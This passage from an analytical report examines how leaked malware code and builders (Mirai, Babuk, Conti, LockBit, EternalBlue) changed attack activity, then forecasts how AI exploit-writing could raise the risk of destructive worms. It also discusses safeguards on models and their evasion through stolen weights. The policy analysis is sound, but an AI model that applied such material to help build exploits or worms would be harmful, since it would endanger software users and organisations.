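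However, the log began on 27 September, three days before the release. It missed the attacks on KrebsOnSecurity and OVH, and three days are far too few to establish a normal rate. The 15,194 attacks therefore indicate how much people used Mirai, but not how much the release added. DDoS attacks were already common. KrebsOnSecurity alone had been hit by 269 of them between July 2012 and September 2016, and customers could buy attacks from rental services. Many of Mirai's targets resembled those of such services, so some of its attacks may have replaced others that would have happened anyway.

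The growth in attack variety is easier to establish. Between 7 August and 30 September 2016, people uploaded 24 different Mirai programs to the malware repository VirusTotal. In the four months from November, Antonakakis and colleagues observed 48 new sets of usernames and passwords. *Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) reports more than 32,000 samples, dozens of variants and over 1,000 control servers collected by May 2018. The sample count exaggerates the variety, because operators usually compile the same code separately for each type of processor. The number of control servers is stronger evidence, though one operator may run several.

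### Competition for the same devices

Many operators were looking for the same badly protected devices, so each new botnet left fewer for the others. Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, measured this competition in early 2018 with 7,500 decoy devices and about 65,000 unused internet addresses. Griffioen used the decoys to identify which variant was trying to break in, and used a flaw in Mirai's random number generator to calculate when each attacking device had become infected.

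Griffioen identified 39 variants on 203,920 devices. The largest, MIORI, was on 75,249 of them, and the variant still using the original name was on 62,235. On average, 27,182 devices became infected each day and 26,757 became clean, so the total hardly changed. Of the new infections, 88.5 percent were on devices that attackers had already exploited. Griffioen describes the operators' competition for devices as largely a zero-sum game.

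However, only about 28,000 devices, roughly one in seven, passed from one variant to another during the study. Mirai disappears when a device restarts, and the same variant often reinfected the device before a rival did. Larger botnets found restarted devices sooner, which put newcomers at a disadvantage.

A small botnet could still grow quickly if its operator found devices that others had missed. The operator of the MASUTA variant added the factory login of an old video recorder, and the number of infected devices in Vietnam rose from 810 to 3,455 in one day. Operators also copied one another's password lists, so such an advantage might not last.

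Each infection led to an average of 1.0033 new ones, barely enough to keep the number of infected devices from falling. Griffioen concluded that even this rate depended on the operators' servers constantly reinfecting devices, and that the variants would otherwise die out. The number of people willing to keep running botnets therefore mattered long after the code became public.

The shortage of devices limited total traffic more than it limited the number of attacks, because an operator can use the same devices many times a day and most targets are easy to overwhelm. The September attack on KrebsOnSecurity reached 623 gigabits per second. Even if all of the roughly 300,000 devices took part, each sent about 2 megabits per second, and at that rate 10,000 devices could send about 20 gigabits per second. Cloudflare, which protects websites against DDoS attacks, reported that 98 percent of the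 network-layer attacks it blocked in the third quarter of 2026 stayed under 1 gigabit per second, a rate it called more than enough to overwhelm a server or website. (Network-layer attacks try to exhaust a target's connection or equipment with sheer traffic.) If 30 operators divide up one large botnet, they may be unable to overwhelm the best-defended targets but can still attack many more small ones.

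### Mirai-derived attacks since 2017

Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, tracked devices infected with Mirai and similar variants until May 2020. The worldwide number peaked in late 2016 and then declined, with a long tail of infections that never disappeared. The pattern differed in some countries, including Egypt, where infections peaked almost a year later, possibly because of newer variants.

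Many later variants added new exploits to the public code. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025) covers four variants that together targeted more than 15 known flaws. One of them, Satori, peaked at almost 700,000 devices, more than all Mirai botnets combined at their 2016 peak.

Mirai's largest descendants appeared much later. In *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, Yoachimik and Pacheco estimate that a botnet called Aisuru controlled 1 to 4 million devices by the third quarter of 2025. Its attacks routinely exceeded 1 terabit per second and were much larger than the attack on KrebsOnSecurity. Censys describes Aisuru as derived from Mirai. It describes Kimwolf, another very large botnet, as a variant of Aisuru that targets Android devices.

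Mirai's apparent prominence depends on the measure used. It launched almost 2 percent of network-layer DDoS attacks in the third quarter of 2025, according to IDM's *DDoS attack surge threatens critical infrastructure*. In August 2026, traffic that Cloudflare classified as Mirai made up 46.5 percent of the network-layer attack traffic it blocked, measured in bytes. These figures do not show that Mirai grew more than twentyfold in a year, because the first is a share of attacks and the second is a share of traffic, and a few very large attacks can account for much of the traffic.

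In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had taken down the control servers of Aisuru, Kimwolf and other botnets. Cloudflare linked the takedown to a fall in attacks above 1 terabit per second, from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. The timing fits poorly, because the number of these attacks rose sixfold just after the takedown before it fell. Cloudflare counted 935 in the first half of the year, which leaves 130 for the first quarter. Part of the rise may have had little to do with Mirai, since Cloudflare also saw attackers switch from botnet floods to methods that bounce traffic off other people's servers.

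Operators soon rebuilt their botnets. Censys found that within four months the number of reported Aisuru control servers had more than doubled from its earlier level, though the count comes from a public database that depends on volunteers' reports. Nokia's researchers found that Kimwolf had split into more than 20 competing botnets, and that the number of devices taking part in attacks each day had risen from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. New Mirai descendants continue to appear, including one that uses infected devices to relay other people's traffic (Poireault, 2026, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies*).

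Not all of these attacks should be counted as harm from the 2016 release. Aisuru's operators look for new flaws themselves, and people with that ability could probably have written a control system or adapted another one in the decade since. Censys notes that the BotenaGo malware follows the same approach without using Mirai's code. The release saved skilled attackers time, but the longer the period studied, the more likely they would have managed without it. Censys attributes Mirai's persistence mainly to the steady supply of insecure devices, which would have attracted attackers anyway.

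### Why Mirai spread more than Zeus

Unrelated groups were running Mirai botnets within weeks of the code's release, whereas the Zeus leak brought no visible surge in operators. One reason is that Mirai required less skill. Zeus users had to write or obtain detailed instructions for each bank's website, while Mirai operators could use the same attack on almost any target. They still had to set up servers, but their attacks could be crude. According to IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war*, the researcher known as MalwareTech guessed in October 2016 that two of the largest Mirai botnets belonged to rental services because their attack attempts were so unsophisticated.

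Mirai operators also did not need money mules, who were probably the bottleneck for Zeus operators. They could sell attacks directly to customers, and those who only wanted to disrupt a rival's game server did not need to earn anything.

Vulnerable devices were also plentiful. Noroozian and colleagues cite a 2010 scan, six years before Mirai, that found more than 500,000 devices with weak factory passwords on the public internet. Zeus operators often paid others to infect computers for them, but Mirai found new devices by itself. There were enough devices for many people to start botnets, though they soon had to compete for them.

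Mirai's release also expanded access more than Zeus's did, because some versions of Zeus were already free, while Mirai's developers had kept their code largely to themselves. Other attackers already had a similar tool in BASHLITE, but Mirai was better at finding and breaking into the same devices.

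## Leaked ransomware code and builders, 2021 to 2026

Many ransomware attackers demand payment for the key to a victim's encrypted files and also threaten to publish stolen data on a leak site, where gangs list victims who have not paid. Several of the largest gangs work as a service. A core group writes the malware and runs the negotiation site, while outside attackers, called affiliates, break into networks for a share of the ransom. LockBit, one of the most active gangs, let affiliates keep up to 80 percent, according to Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs*.

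The baseline should include this arrangement because, by 2021, a criminal who could not program could already get good ransomware by joining such a gang. Leaked code let the same person keep the whole ransom and ignore the gang's rules, but it did not come with the gang's services. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) notes that the operators of earlier, less targeted ransomware also often modified leaked or shared source code.

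### The Babuk, Conti and LockBit leaks

The Babuk gang began attacking companies in early 2021 and shut down shortly after an attack on the police department of Washington, D.C. In June 2021 someone uploaded the gang's ransomware builder to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and in September an alleged member published the full source code. The ransomware had versions for Windows, for network storage devices and for ESXi, VMware's software for running many virtual computers on one server. An attacker who encrypts an ESXi server can disable all of those computers at once.

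Conti's internal chats and source code leaked in early 2022, around the time Russia invaded Ukraine, and the gang shut down its service that May. In September 2022, two Twitter accounts published the builder for LockBit 3.0, a version researchers had first detected in June. Cisco's security research arm, Talos, describes this leak as a protest by affiliates against the gang's policies. LockBit kept operating after the leak, unlike Babuk and Conti.

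### Source code and builders

A person with source code still has to install the right programming tools, change the parts that refer to the original gang and fix whatever breaks before they have a working program. A builder, like the one sold with Zeus, does this automatically. LockBit's builder also produced the encryption keys and a matching decryption program, as Kaspersky's *Using the LockBit builder to generate targeted ransomware* describes.

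Source code is more useful to skilled attackers, who can adapt it as they did with Zeus. SentinelLABS's *Hypervisor Ransomware*, a 2023 study of Babuk's descendants, describes a possible example involving the Conti gang. Leaked chats show that Conti had trouble getting its own ESXi ransomware to work. A Conti version for ESXi appeared in April 2022, seven months after the Babuk leak, and an apparent forerunner closely resembled Babuk's code. If Conti borrowed that code, the leak helped one of the most capable gangs solve a problem that required specialist skills. SentinelLABS also thinks several gangs may have hired the same developer, since few ransomware programmers know Linux well.

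An AI assistant that can adapt and compile code on request would give someone who has only leaked source code much of what a leaked builder provides.

### The delay between leak and use

Criminals used both builders almost immediately. Vumetric's *Leaked Babuk Locker ransomware builder used in new attacks* (2021) reports a very active campaign using the Babuk builder within about a week of its discovery. The attacker asked each victim for only 0.006 bitcoin, about $210, whereas Babuk had demanded hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Kaspersky investigated an attack that used LockBit's builder right after it leaked, according to SC Media's *LockBit code leak sparks wave of RaaS attacks*. The attackers called themselves the National Hazard Agency, a previously unknown name, and demanded $3 million.

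Babuk's source code took much longer to spread. Until early 2022 there was little sign of anyone using it, apart from a short-lived "Babuk 2.0" and an occasional Windows variant, so a study that ended six months after the leak would have found almost no effect. SentinelLABS tied the code to ten families of ESXi ransomware that emerged between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023.

Lack of skill is only one possible reason for the delay. SentinelLABS warns that researchers focus on Windows and can overlook activity on Linux, so some families may have been in use before anyone noticed. The builder leaked in June 2021 could already make ransomware for ESXi, according to tests reported by Security Affairs, so an easy tool was available. Demand may have grown later, as large gangs showed that ESXi servers were profitable targets.

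### Counts of variants

Kaspersky analysed 396 different LockBit 3.0 samples from its own intelligence platforms. Most of them, 312 according to Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors*, came from the leaked builders. In 77 samples the ransom note did not mention LockBit, which Kaspersky took as a sign that outsiders had made them. Outsiders could also leave the name in to frighten victims, so they may have made more than 77. The builder produces several versions of the ransomware at once, so a single attack can leave several samples and these figures do not measure the number of attacks.

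Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, identified 88 "new" ransomware variants in the first four months of 2023. Its analyst Allan Liska said that most of them were recycled code from Babuk, Conti, LockBit and other families (The Record, *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 'Babuk' imitators*). The company counted 538 new variants in all of 2023 (The Record, *Ransomware payments doubled to more than $1 billion in 2023*).

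Other companies saw no such growth. Rapid7's *Ransomware Radar Report* (2024) counted 43 new families in 2023, down from 95 in 2022. SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, found just over 50 new families and variants, about as many as in each of the previous two years. Recorded Future's total is more than twelve times Rapid7's, probably because the companies disagree about when a modified copy counts as new.

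Mandiant's figures are the most informative about whether leaked code replaced other ransomware or added to it. *Ransomware Rebounds* (Sadayappan, Riddle et al., 2024) reports that variants of older ransomware made up about a third of the new families Mandiant observed in 2023, a share that had risen steadily. If the total number of new families stayed level while the share of variants grew, many of the people who reused old code would probably have written or bought something else without it. However, Mandiant's collection does not cover all ransomware, and it may miss the smallest operators, who have the most to gain from free code.

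### Victims and payments since 2021

The table shows three counts of attacks or victims and one estimate of ransom payments. The counts come from Recorded Future, as quoted in Rankiteo's *Chainalysis*; CTIIC's *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025), a US intelligence summary; and the tracking website Ransomware.live, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Top Ransomware Trends of 2025*. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated the payments. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* gives the 2021 figure, and The Record gives the 2022 figure. The later figures come from Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) and *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*.

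| Year | Recorded Future | CTIIC | Ransomware.live | Ransom payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,866 | – | – | $983 million |
| 2022 | 2,581 | 2,593 | – | $567 million |
| 2023 | 4,399 | 4,591 | 5,336 | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | – | 5,289 | 6,129 | $892 million |
| 2025 | – | – | 7,902 | $820 million |

Chainalysis usually revises its totals upward as it identifies more of the gangs' wallets, and expects the 2025 figure to approach or exceed $900 million. The number of victims has stayed high in 2026. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* counted 2,122 new victims named on leak sites in the first quarter, after a record 2,416 in the last quarter of 2025.

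Ransomware attacks rose steeply in 2023, the first full year after the LockBit leak and the period when most of the Babuk descendants were discovered. By contrast, the number of new Zeus botnets did not surge after the Zeus source code leaked. But several other things changed while ransomware attacks were rising.

The comparison with 2022 exaggerates the rise because 2022 was an unusually quiet year. Recorded Future's count for 2023 is 70 percent above 2022 but 53 percent above 2021. Chainalysis attributed the fall in payments in 2022 to the war in Ukraine, which diverted some gangs to espionage or sabotage and made victims afraid that paying would break sanctions. Sadayappan and colleagues also mention the disruption from Conti's leaked chats.

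Mandiant's caseload grew much less than the leak sites did. The company handled 15 percent fewer ransomware incidents in 2022 than in 2021, according to TechTarget's *Chainalysis*, and Sadayappan and colleagues report an increase of just over 20 percent in 2023, so the 2023 total was only slightly above that of 2021. A single firm's caseload depends on its clients and staff, but Mandiant's shows little sign of a surge after the leaks.

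Part of the 2023 increase in payments came from the Clop gang, which made more than $100 million without leaked ransomware by exploiting a flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer program. New groups also cannot account for all of the additional attacks. About 25 percent of leak-site posts in 2023 came from groups that had started that year, according to WithSecure figures in ITPro's *29 new ransomware groups have emerged in 2023 as attacks intensify*, and Mandiant found that about 30 percent were on new sites. Applying these shares to Recorded Future's total gives roughly 1,100 to 1,300 attacks by new groups, but the total had risen by 1,818. Even if every new group had depended on leaked code, established groups would account for more than a quarter of the rise. Some established groups may also have used leaked code, and some of the "new" groups were old ones under new names.

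After 2023 the attack counts become harder to interpret because fewer victims paid. Chainalysis estimates that the share paying fell from 78.9 percent in 2022 to 28.8 percent in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. If gangs listed only the victims who refused, 1,000 attacks would have produced 211 leak-site posts in 2022 and 712 in 2025. The real effect is smaller, since gangs list some victims who pay, and another estimate put the paying share at 29 percent as early as the end of 2023. Gangs also repeat and invent victims, which Liska told Chainalysis made up as much as 68 percent of LockBit's posts after the police acted against it.

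That police operation, in February 2024, is another reason why the number of groups grew. Payments to LockBit fell by about 79 percent in the second half of the year, and CTIIC reports that criminals moved to other gangs or created new variants. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* found that 47 of 85 leak sites had listed fewer than ten victims in the quarter, and suggested that more affiliates were working alone after several large gangs had closed. Leaked builders may have made this easier by giving tools to affiliates displaced by the police operation. Without the leaks, many of these affiliates could have joined Qilin or Akira, two large gangs that grew as others disappeared.

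The yearly totals are consistent with the leaks having a moderate effect on attack volume, or none. Nobody has compared them with totals for attackers unaffected by the leaks, and so many other factors affected attack volume in 2022 and 2023 that it is impossible to tell from the totals alone whether the leaks increased it.

The clearest case of added harm comes from the former Soviet Union. LockBit barred its affiliates from attacking the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of countries that includes Russia, but Kaspersky found the leaked builder in attacks on companies there. The leak let these attackers avoid that ban, though they might otherwise have used Babuk's code. CTIIC observed no claimed attacks in Russia in 2024, so leak-site statistics probably miss such cases.

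### The share of attacks made with leaked code

There seems to be no published estimate of the share of attacks made with leaked code. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest substitute, a breakdown of the 2025 cases that Mandiant investigated. Akira's ransomware appeared in almost 30 percent of cases. Conti's appeared in only "a handful", including one by a group called Gunra, whose program derived largely from the Conti code leaked three years earlier. The breakdown also lists Babuk and one of its descendants, but not LockBit 3.0, which had tied for first place in 2024.

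The 2024 result does not show how much the leaked builder contributed, because the gang's own affiliates used the same ransomware. The handful of cases named in the 2025 breakdown is a minimum, because some borrowed code appears under other names. For example, Mandiant lists Play separately, although SentinelLABS traced Play's ESXi version to Babuk.

Mandiant's clients are also unlikely to include the victims of the smallest operators. Cisco Talos found that several groups using leaked code or builders demanded between $3.50 and $4,390, while well-known gangs typically asked for millions. Many of the groups in this comparison used Chaos, a simpler kit whose builder leaked in 2022, so their demands may not be typical of attackers who used Babuk or LockBit. RA Group, for example, built its ransomware from Babuk's code and attacked manufacturers, insurers and drug companies in several countries.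 Leaked code may account for a large share of attacks and a much smaller share of the damage, but the available data are insufficient to confirm either.

### Entry, negotiation and laundering

None of the leaked programs could break into a company. *Money Over Morals* (2023) describes how Conti had relied on Trickbot, separate malware that infected victims first. In one attack with the LockBit builder, the attacker got in through an exposed server and somehow obtained an administrator's password before making a version of the ransomware for that network. A third of Mandiant's 2025 cases began with a confirmed or suspected software exploit, and stolen passwords were another common route.

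Access brokers break into networks and sell the access to other criminals. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to these brokers in 2025, compared with $820 million in ransoms. The average price of access fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, though control over a whole corporate network still costs far more. Cheaper access may be one cause of the rise in attacks. Ransom payments and leak-site posts also tend to rise about 30 days after unusually large payments to brokers. This would happen if access limited the number of attacks, but also if attackers simply bought access whenever they planned a campaign.

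Attackers must also persuade victims to pay. LockBit had its own negotiation platform, while the National Hazard Agency relied on email and a messaging service. *Inside LockBit* (2025) analysed 51 negotiations from a later leak of the gang's management panel and found that affiliates followed a stable routine. A newcomer could learn that routine from the leaked chats, but could not copy an established gang's reputation for handing over working decryption keys.

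Laundering is probably less of an obstacle than it was for Zeus operators, because ransomware victims pay in cryptocurrency and attackers do not need a money mule in each victim's country. But attackers still have to convert the money without revealing who they are. In 2024, ransomware operators left unusually large sums in their own wallets, which Chainalysis attributes mainly to fear of the police. Chainalysis also found that gangs whose malware may share code or a builder launder money in different ways, so each apparently makes its own arrangements.

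### What defenders gained

Leaked code gives defenders a reference copy of the malware. SentinelLABS searched for Babuk's descendants using an ungrammatical status message the original programmer had left in the code. It then compiled its own copy of Babuk and compared each suspected descendant with it. It found little similarity between Babuk and ESXiArgs, ransomware that hit more than 3,800 organisations in early 2023 and that some reports had wrongly traced to Babuk's code. Cisco Talos still listed ESXiArgs among Babuk's descendants later that year. Counting that campaign as a result of the leak would greatly overstate the harm it caused.

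Kaspersky used the LockBit builder to learn how the ransomware stores its settings, then read the settings of hundreds of samples. Most attackers had kept the defaults or changed very little. SentinelLABS likewise expects attackers with few resources to leave Babuk's code mostly unchanged. Cisco Talos argues that defenders can use the similarities between variants to write detection rules that block new ones early. These similarities also make it harder to identify who is behind an attack, because unrelated groups leave nearly identical traces.

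The gains for decryption were smaller. Kaspersky encrypted test files with ransomware from LockBit's builder and recovered them with the decryption program made alongside it, but in a real attack the criminal keeps that program. Leaked builders may even have removed an advantage defenders had over beginners. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that many small gangs use badly designed malware that researchers can defeat. A beginner with LockBit's builder instead gets encryption that has already worked for professionals.

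Police seized more than 7,000 decryption keys in their operation against LockBit. The keys did not help victims of independent attackers who used the leaked builder, because those attackers had generated their own keys and never shared them with the gang.

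## The leaked NSA exploits of 2017 and a forecast for AI

The ransomware leaks gave criminals a program for encrypting files but no way into a victim's network. An earlier leak had provided one. On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published Windows exploits it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The most important, EternalBlue, let an attacker take full control of a computer over a network without a password or a click from the user.

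According to Halstead and Righetti, NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit, EternalBlue, which the agency then used for espionage for at least five years. The Shadow Brokers tried to auction their stolen tools in 2016, hoping for $560 million, and received bids of about $1,000. They had not revealed that they had EternalBlue, so the bids do not show what it was worth.

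The NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017, and Microsoft released a patch to repair the flaw on 14 March, a month before the leak. About 400 million computers had been vulnerable until then, and many owners were slow to install the patch.

Attackers built the exploits into two worms, programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. WannaCry appeared on 12 May, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It reached about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours, then slowed sharply when a researcher registered a web address that turned out to work as an off switch. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered through accounting software that most Ukrainian companies used, spread inside their networks and made files unrecoverable, although it displayed a ransom demand. Halstead and Righetti attribute WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia.

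EternalBlue worked only on computers without the patch, so the patch protected computers that had it against WannaCry. It gave only partial protection against NotPetya, which also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to patched ones.

### What the worms cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, which may make them the costliest cyberattacks ever. Both figures are rough. The NotPetya estimate relies mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who added up $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies outside Ukraine and estimated that businesses further down the supply chain lost $7.3 billion in revenue. The total leaves out Ukraine, which had about three quarters of the infections. But it probably also includes some sales that went to competitors and so were not lost to the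 economy as a whole. A cruder estimate, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP, puts the worldwide total at only $2.6 billion.

Halstead and Righetti found no systematic study of WannaCry's total cost, so they extrapolated from an estimated £6 million cost to English hospitals and specialist clinics and got about $1 billion. They also calculated an upper limit of about $4 billion by assuming that each WannaCry infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection.

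Either worm could have done much more damage. The attackers had designed NotPetya to confine its damage to Ukraine, and WannaCry without its off switch might have infected tens of millions of computers. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion in 2017. For a worm released today, they use an upper limit of about $150 billion, based on scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's.

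### Exploits as the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti argue that destructive worms are rare because "elite exploits" are scarce. They define these as exploits that require no user action, let an attacker run code remotely, give at least administrator rights and work against more than 10 million systems.

Their main evidence is the timing. In a dataset of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023, only WannaCry and NotPetya appeared after 2008, both within eleven weeks of the leak. Prices also suggest that exploits are the scarce part. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while a program that encrypts or wipes files, like those in the two worms, costs about $1,000.

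WannaCry's development fits this explanation especially well. Researchers found an early version in February 2017 that had no means of spreading. Four weeks after EternalBlue became public, the attackers released a version that used it to spread.

NotPetya fits less well. The Russian group behind it began work in December 2016 and may have had the stolen exploits by February, two months before anyone could download them. NotPetya could also spread using stolen passwords. It might have done considerable damage without the public leak, so counting the whole $10 billion as the leak's marginal harm would be a mistake.

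A larger difficulty is that states carried out both attacks. Before 2005, individual hackers released many worms, some apparently just to show off their skill. Halstead and Righetti think it almost certain that some individuals today would release a destructive worm if they could. Yet in the months after the leak, when anyone could download EternalBlue, no individual launched a comparable attack.

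The closest case to an exception is EternalRocks, a worm that appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the NSA's tools. It did no deliberate damage, and its developer shut it down after press coverage. Nobody knows how skilled the developer was, so the case does not show whether an ordinary hacker could have built WannaCry.

The absence of other attacks suggests a second bottleneck. Turning an exploit into a working worm takes skill, and even the North Korean attackers made many errors in WannaCry's code. Halstead and Righetti also estimate that the leaked exploits would have remained useful for a large attack for only about three months, until most computers had the patch. A lone hacker may have been able to write a worm, but not within that time.

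An AI system could remove both obstacles. A model that can write elite exploits would probably also be good at writing the rest of a worm, since both require programming skill. If it found a flaw unknown to the software's maker, no patch would exist when the attack began.

It is also unclear what the leak changed for the two states. North Korea may have been unable to develop such an exploit. Russia probably could, but a worm exposes the exploit it uses, and software makers then repair the flaw, so a state would usually rather save a good exploit for espionage. Russia had much less to lose by using a leaked one, because it was already public and Microsoft had released a patch. Elite exploits were scarce in either case, but the leak may have let Russia attack without giving up a secret exploit, rather than made an attack possible.

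The lack of major worms between 2009 and 2016 may also have had other causes. Criminals can make more money from targeted attacks, and worms attract the police. The Ukrainian group behind Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about 10 million computers, never used it for a significant attack because it had drawn so much attention. Two worms from a single leak are a very small sample. The evidence supports the claim that exploits were a bottleneck for teams that could do everything else, but it does not show that exploits alone would be enough for individual hackers.

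### The risk model

Halstead and Righetti forecast what AI might change by estimating the capability and willingness of five classes of attacker, and the damage a worm would do. Their model covers only the first major worm in a year, because that worm might lead people to improve their security or inspire imitators. Unlike the four-factor formula, it does not count repeated attempts.

Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in a class would release a destructive worm within a year if able to. Capability includes both developing an elite exploit and doing the rest of the work once an exploit is available. The table gives Halstead and Righetti's median estimates, assuming a year of effort and no further improvements in AI.

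| Class of attacker | Willing | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Individual professional hacker | 85% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 6% | 33% |
| State team of 100 | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| State team of 1,000 | 3% | 95% | 100% |

Multiplying the figures in a row gives the chance that a class launches a worm. For the largest state teams this is 0.03 × 0.95 × 1.00, or about 2.9 percent. If p₁ to p₅ are the results for the five classes, the chance of at least one attack is:

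1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The median estimates give about 4 percent a year, nearly all of it from states. If a worm did $50 billion of damage, a figure chosen for illustration, the expected harm would be about $2.1 billion a year.

In the AI scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that frontier models enable 25 percent of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time effort. Halstead and Righetti assume that these models are open-weight and have no safeguards. They also leave out any benefit to defenders.

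A rough calculation shows how much the scenario raises the risk. People surveyed for the study put the number of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, so a quarter of them would be at least 2,500 people. With that many able to develop an exploit, the table's 0.1 percent can be replaced with 100 percent for the class. If every other figure stays the same, the chance that this class launches a worm rises from almost zero to 0.85 × 1.00 × 0.08, or 6.8 percent. This raises the chance of an attack by anyone from about 4 percent to 11 percent, and the marginal risk is about $3.3 billion a year at $50 billion per worm. Halstead and Righetti simulated a range of values for each estimate and found an increase of roughly $1–10 billion a year.

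This result depends heavily on the 8 percent chance that professional hackers can do the rest of the work. Halstead and Righetti give a range of 1 to 20 percent for that chance, which puts the total chance of an attack between 5 and 20 percent in the rough calculation. The median expert they surveyed put the hackers' chance at about zero. If that is right, exploits alone would hardly help these hackers, and most of the added risk would have to come from other attackers or from AI that also helped to write the worm.

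Opinions differed even more about teams of experienced hackers, which include well-known criminal gangs. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that any such team would be willing at 4 percent, partly because no gang has released a worm intended to cause widespread destruction. The median estimate was 60 percent among experts and 90 percent among superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. If AI made these teams capable, it would add little risk on the first estimate and a great deal on the other two.

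### The survey

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts responded. In December and January, 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts responded, and the median of four answers can change a lot when one expert changes an answer. The experts were people the team could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study.

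Respondents in the first wave estimated the overall risk directly, as well as parts of the model. The median expert thought the AI scenario would raise the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 from about 12 percent to 41 percent. The median superforecaster thought it would raise the chance from about 5 percent to 15 percent. Both groups thus expected the scenario to roughly triple the risk, though the experts' baseline was higher.

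The same people also estimated the total damage from all destructive worms in 2026:

| Respondent | Without further AI progress | In the AI scenario | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion | $52 billion |
| Median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion | $23 billion |

These increases are far larger than the $1–10 billion from the risk model, partly because they cover every worm in the year instead of only the first. But the baselines are also about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti consider these baselines implausible and give more weight to the risk model. The agreement that risk would increase several times over is more useful than the dollar amounts, although it came from a small group who had all read the same background paper.

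### Safeguards and early access for defenders

The survey compared immediate open-weight release without safeguards to two other policies. In the first, the company keeps the model closed and adds safeguards against requests for exploits. In the second, the company releases the weights to everyone, but four months earlier it gives an unrestricted version to selected defenders: Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations of vetted security researchers.

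The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both policies to reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They expected safeguards to work mainly against less skilled attackers. A sophisticated group might evade the safeguards or steal the model's weights, then sell exploits to people who could not get them from the model directly.

Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders, who must find flaws, write patches and get users to install them. Halstead and Righetti think 90 percent of users of widely used software install a patch within two weeks to three months of its release. A flaw that defenders find in the third month could therefore still be unpatched on many computers when the weights come out. Some respondents added that attackers could use the released weights to look for new flaws indefinitely.

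In the longer term, defenders have an advantage because they can use AI to check software before they sell it. Halstead and Righetti expect this to start helping 6 to 12 months after the AI tools appear, as new software replaces old. They expect the greatest danger in the first weeks and months, when AI already helps attackers write exploits but users still install patches at their usual speed.

### What 2026 models have changed

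At the time of the survey, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. That gap has largely closed. One Claude model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox flaws, while Claude Mythos, released to selected organisations in April 2026, produced 181. The median respondents had expected AI to reach the scenario's level of capability between 2029 and 2032, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those forecasts conservative.

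Patches may also offer less protection than they did in 2017. Attackers can study a patch to learn what was wrong with the software, but turning that information into an exploit used to take them days or weeks. In a test on recently repaired Windows flaws, Mythos produced its first exploit within 31 minutes of the patch becoming available. If attackers had a similar model, a computer whose owner waited a month to update could be exposed for nearly all of that month.

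Other parts of the scenario had not come true when Halstead and Righetti finished their study in mid-2026. No developer had released a model like Mythos without safeguards. Expert teams with large computing budgets had obtained the most impressive results, whereas the scenario concerns individual hackers working for three months. None of the published exploits met all four criteria for an elite exploit. The closest gave full control of FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on far fewer than 10 million computers. But Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet the scenario's conditions.

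### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, attackers learned about two serious flaws in PHP before a patch was available. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. Security researchers had reported them after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

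The order of events was worse for defenders than in 2017. Microsoft had released its patch a month before the Shadow Brokers leak, but PHP's developers released theirs on 21 October, after word of the flaws had leaked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that demonstration exploits were also appearing by the time the patches came out.

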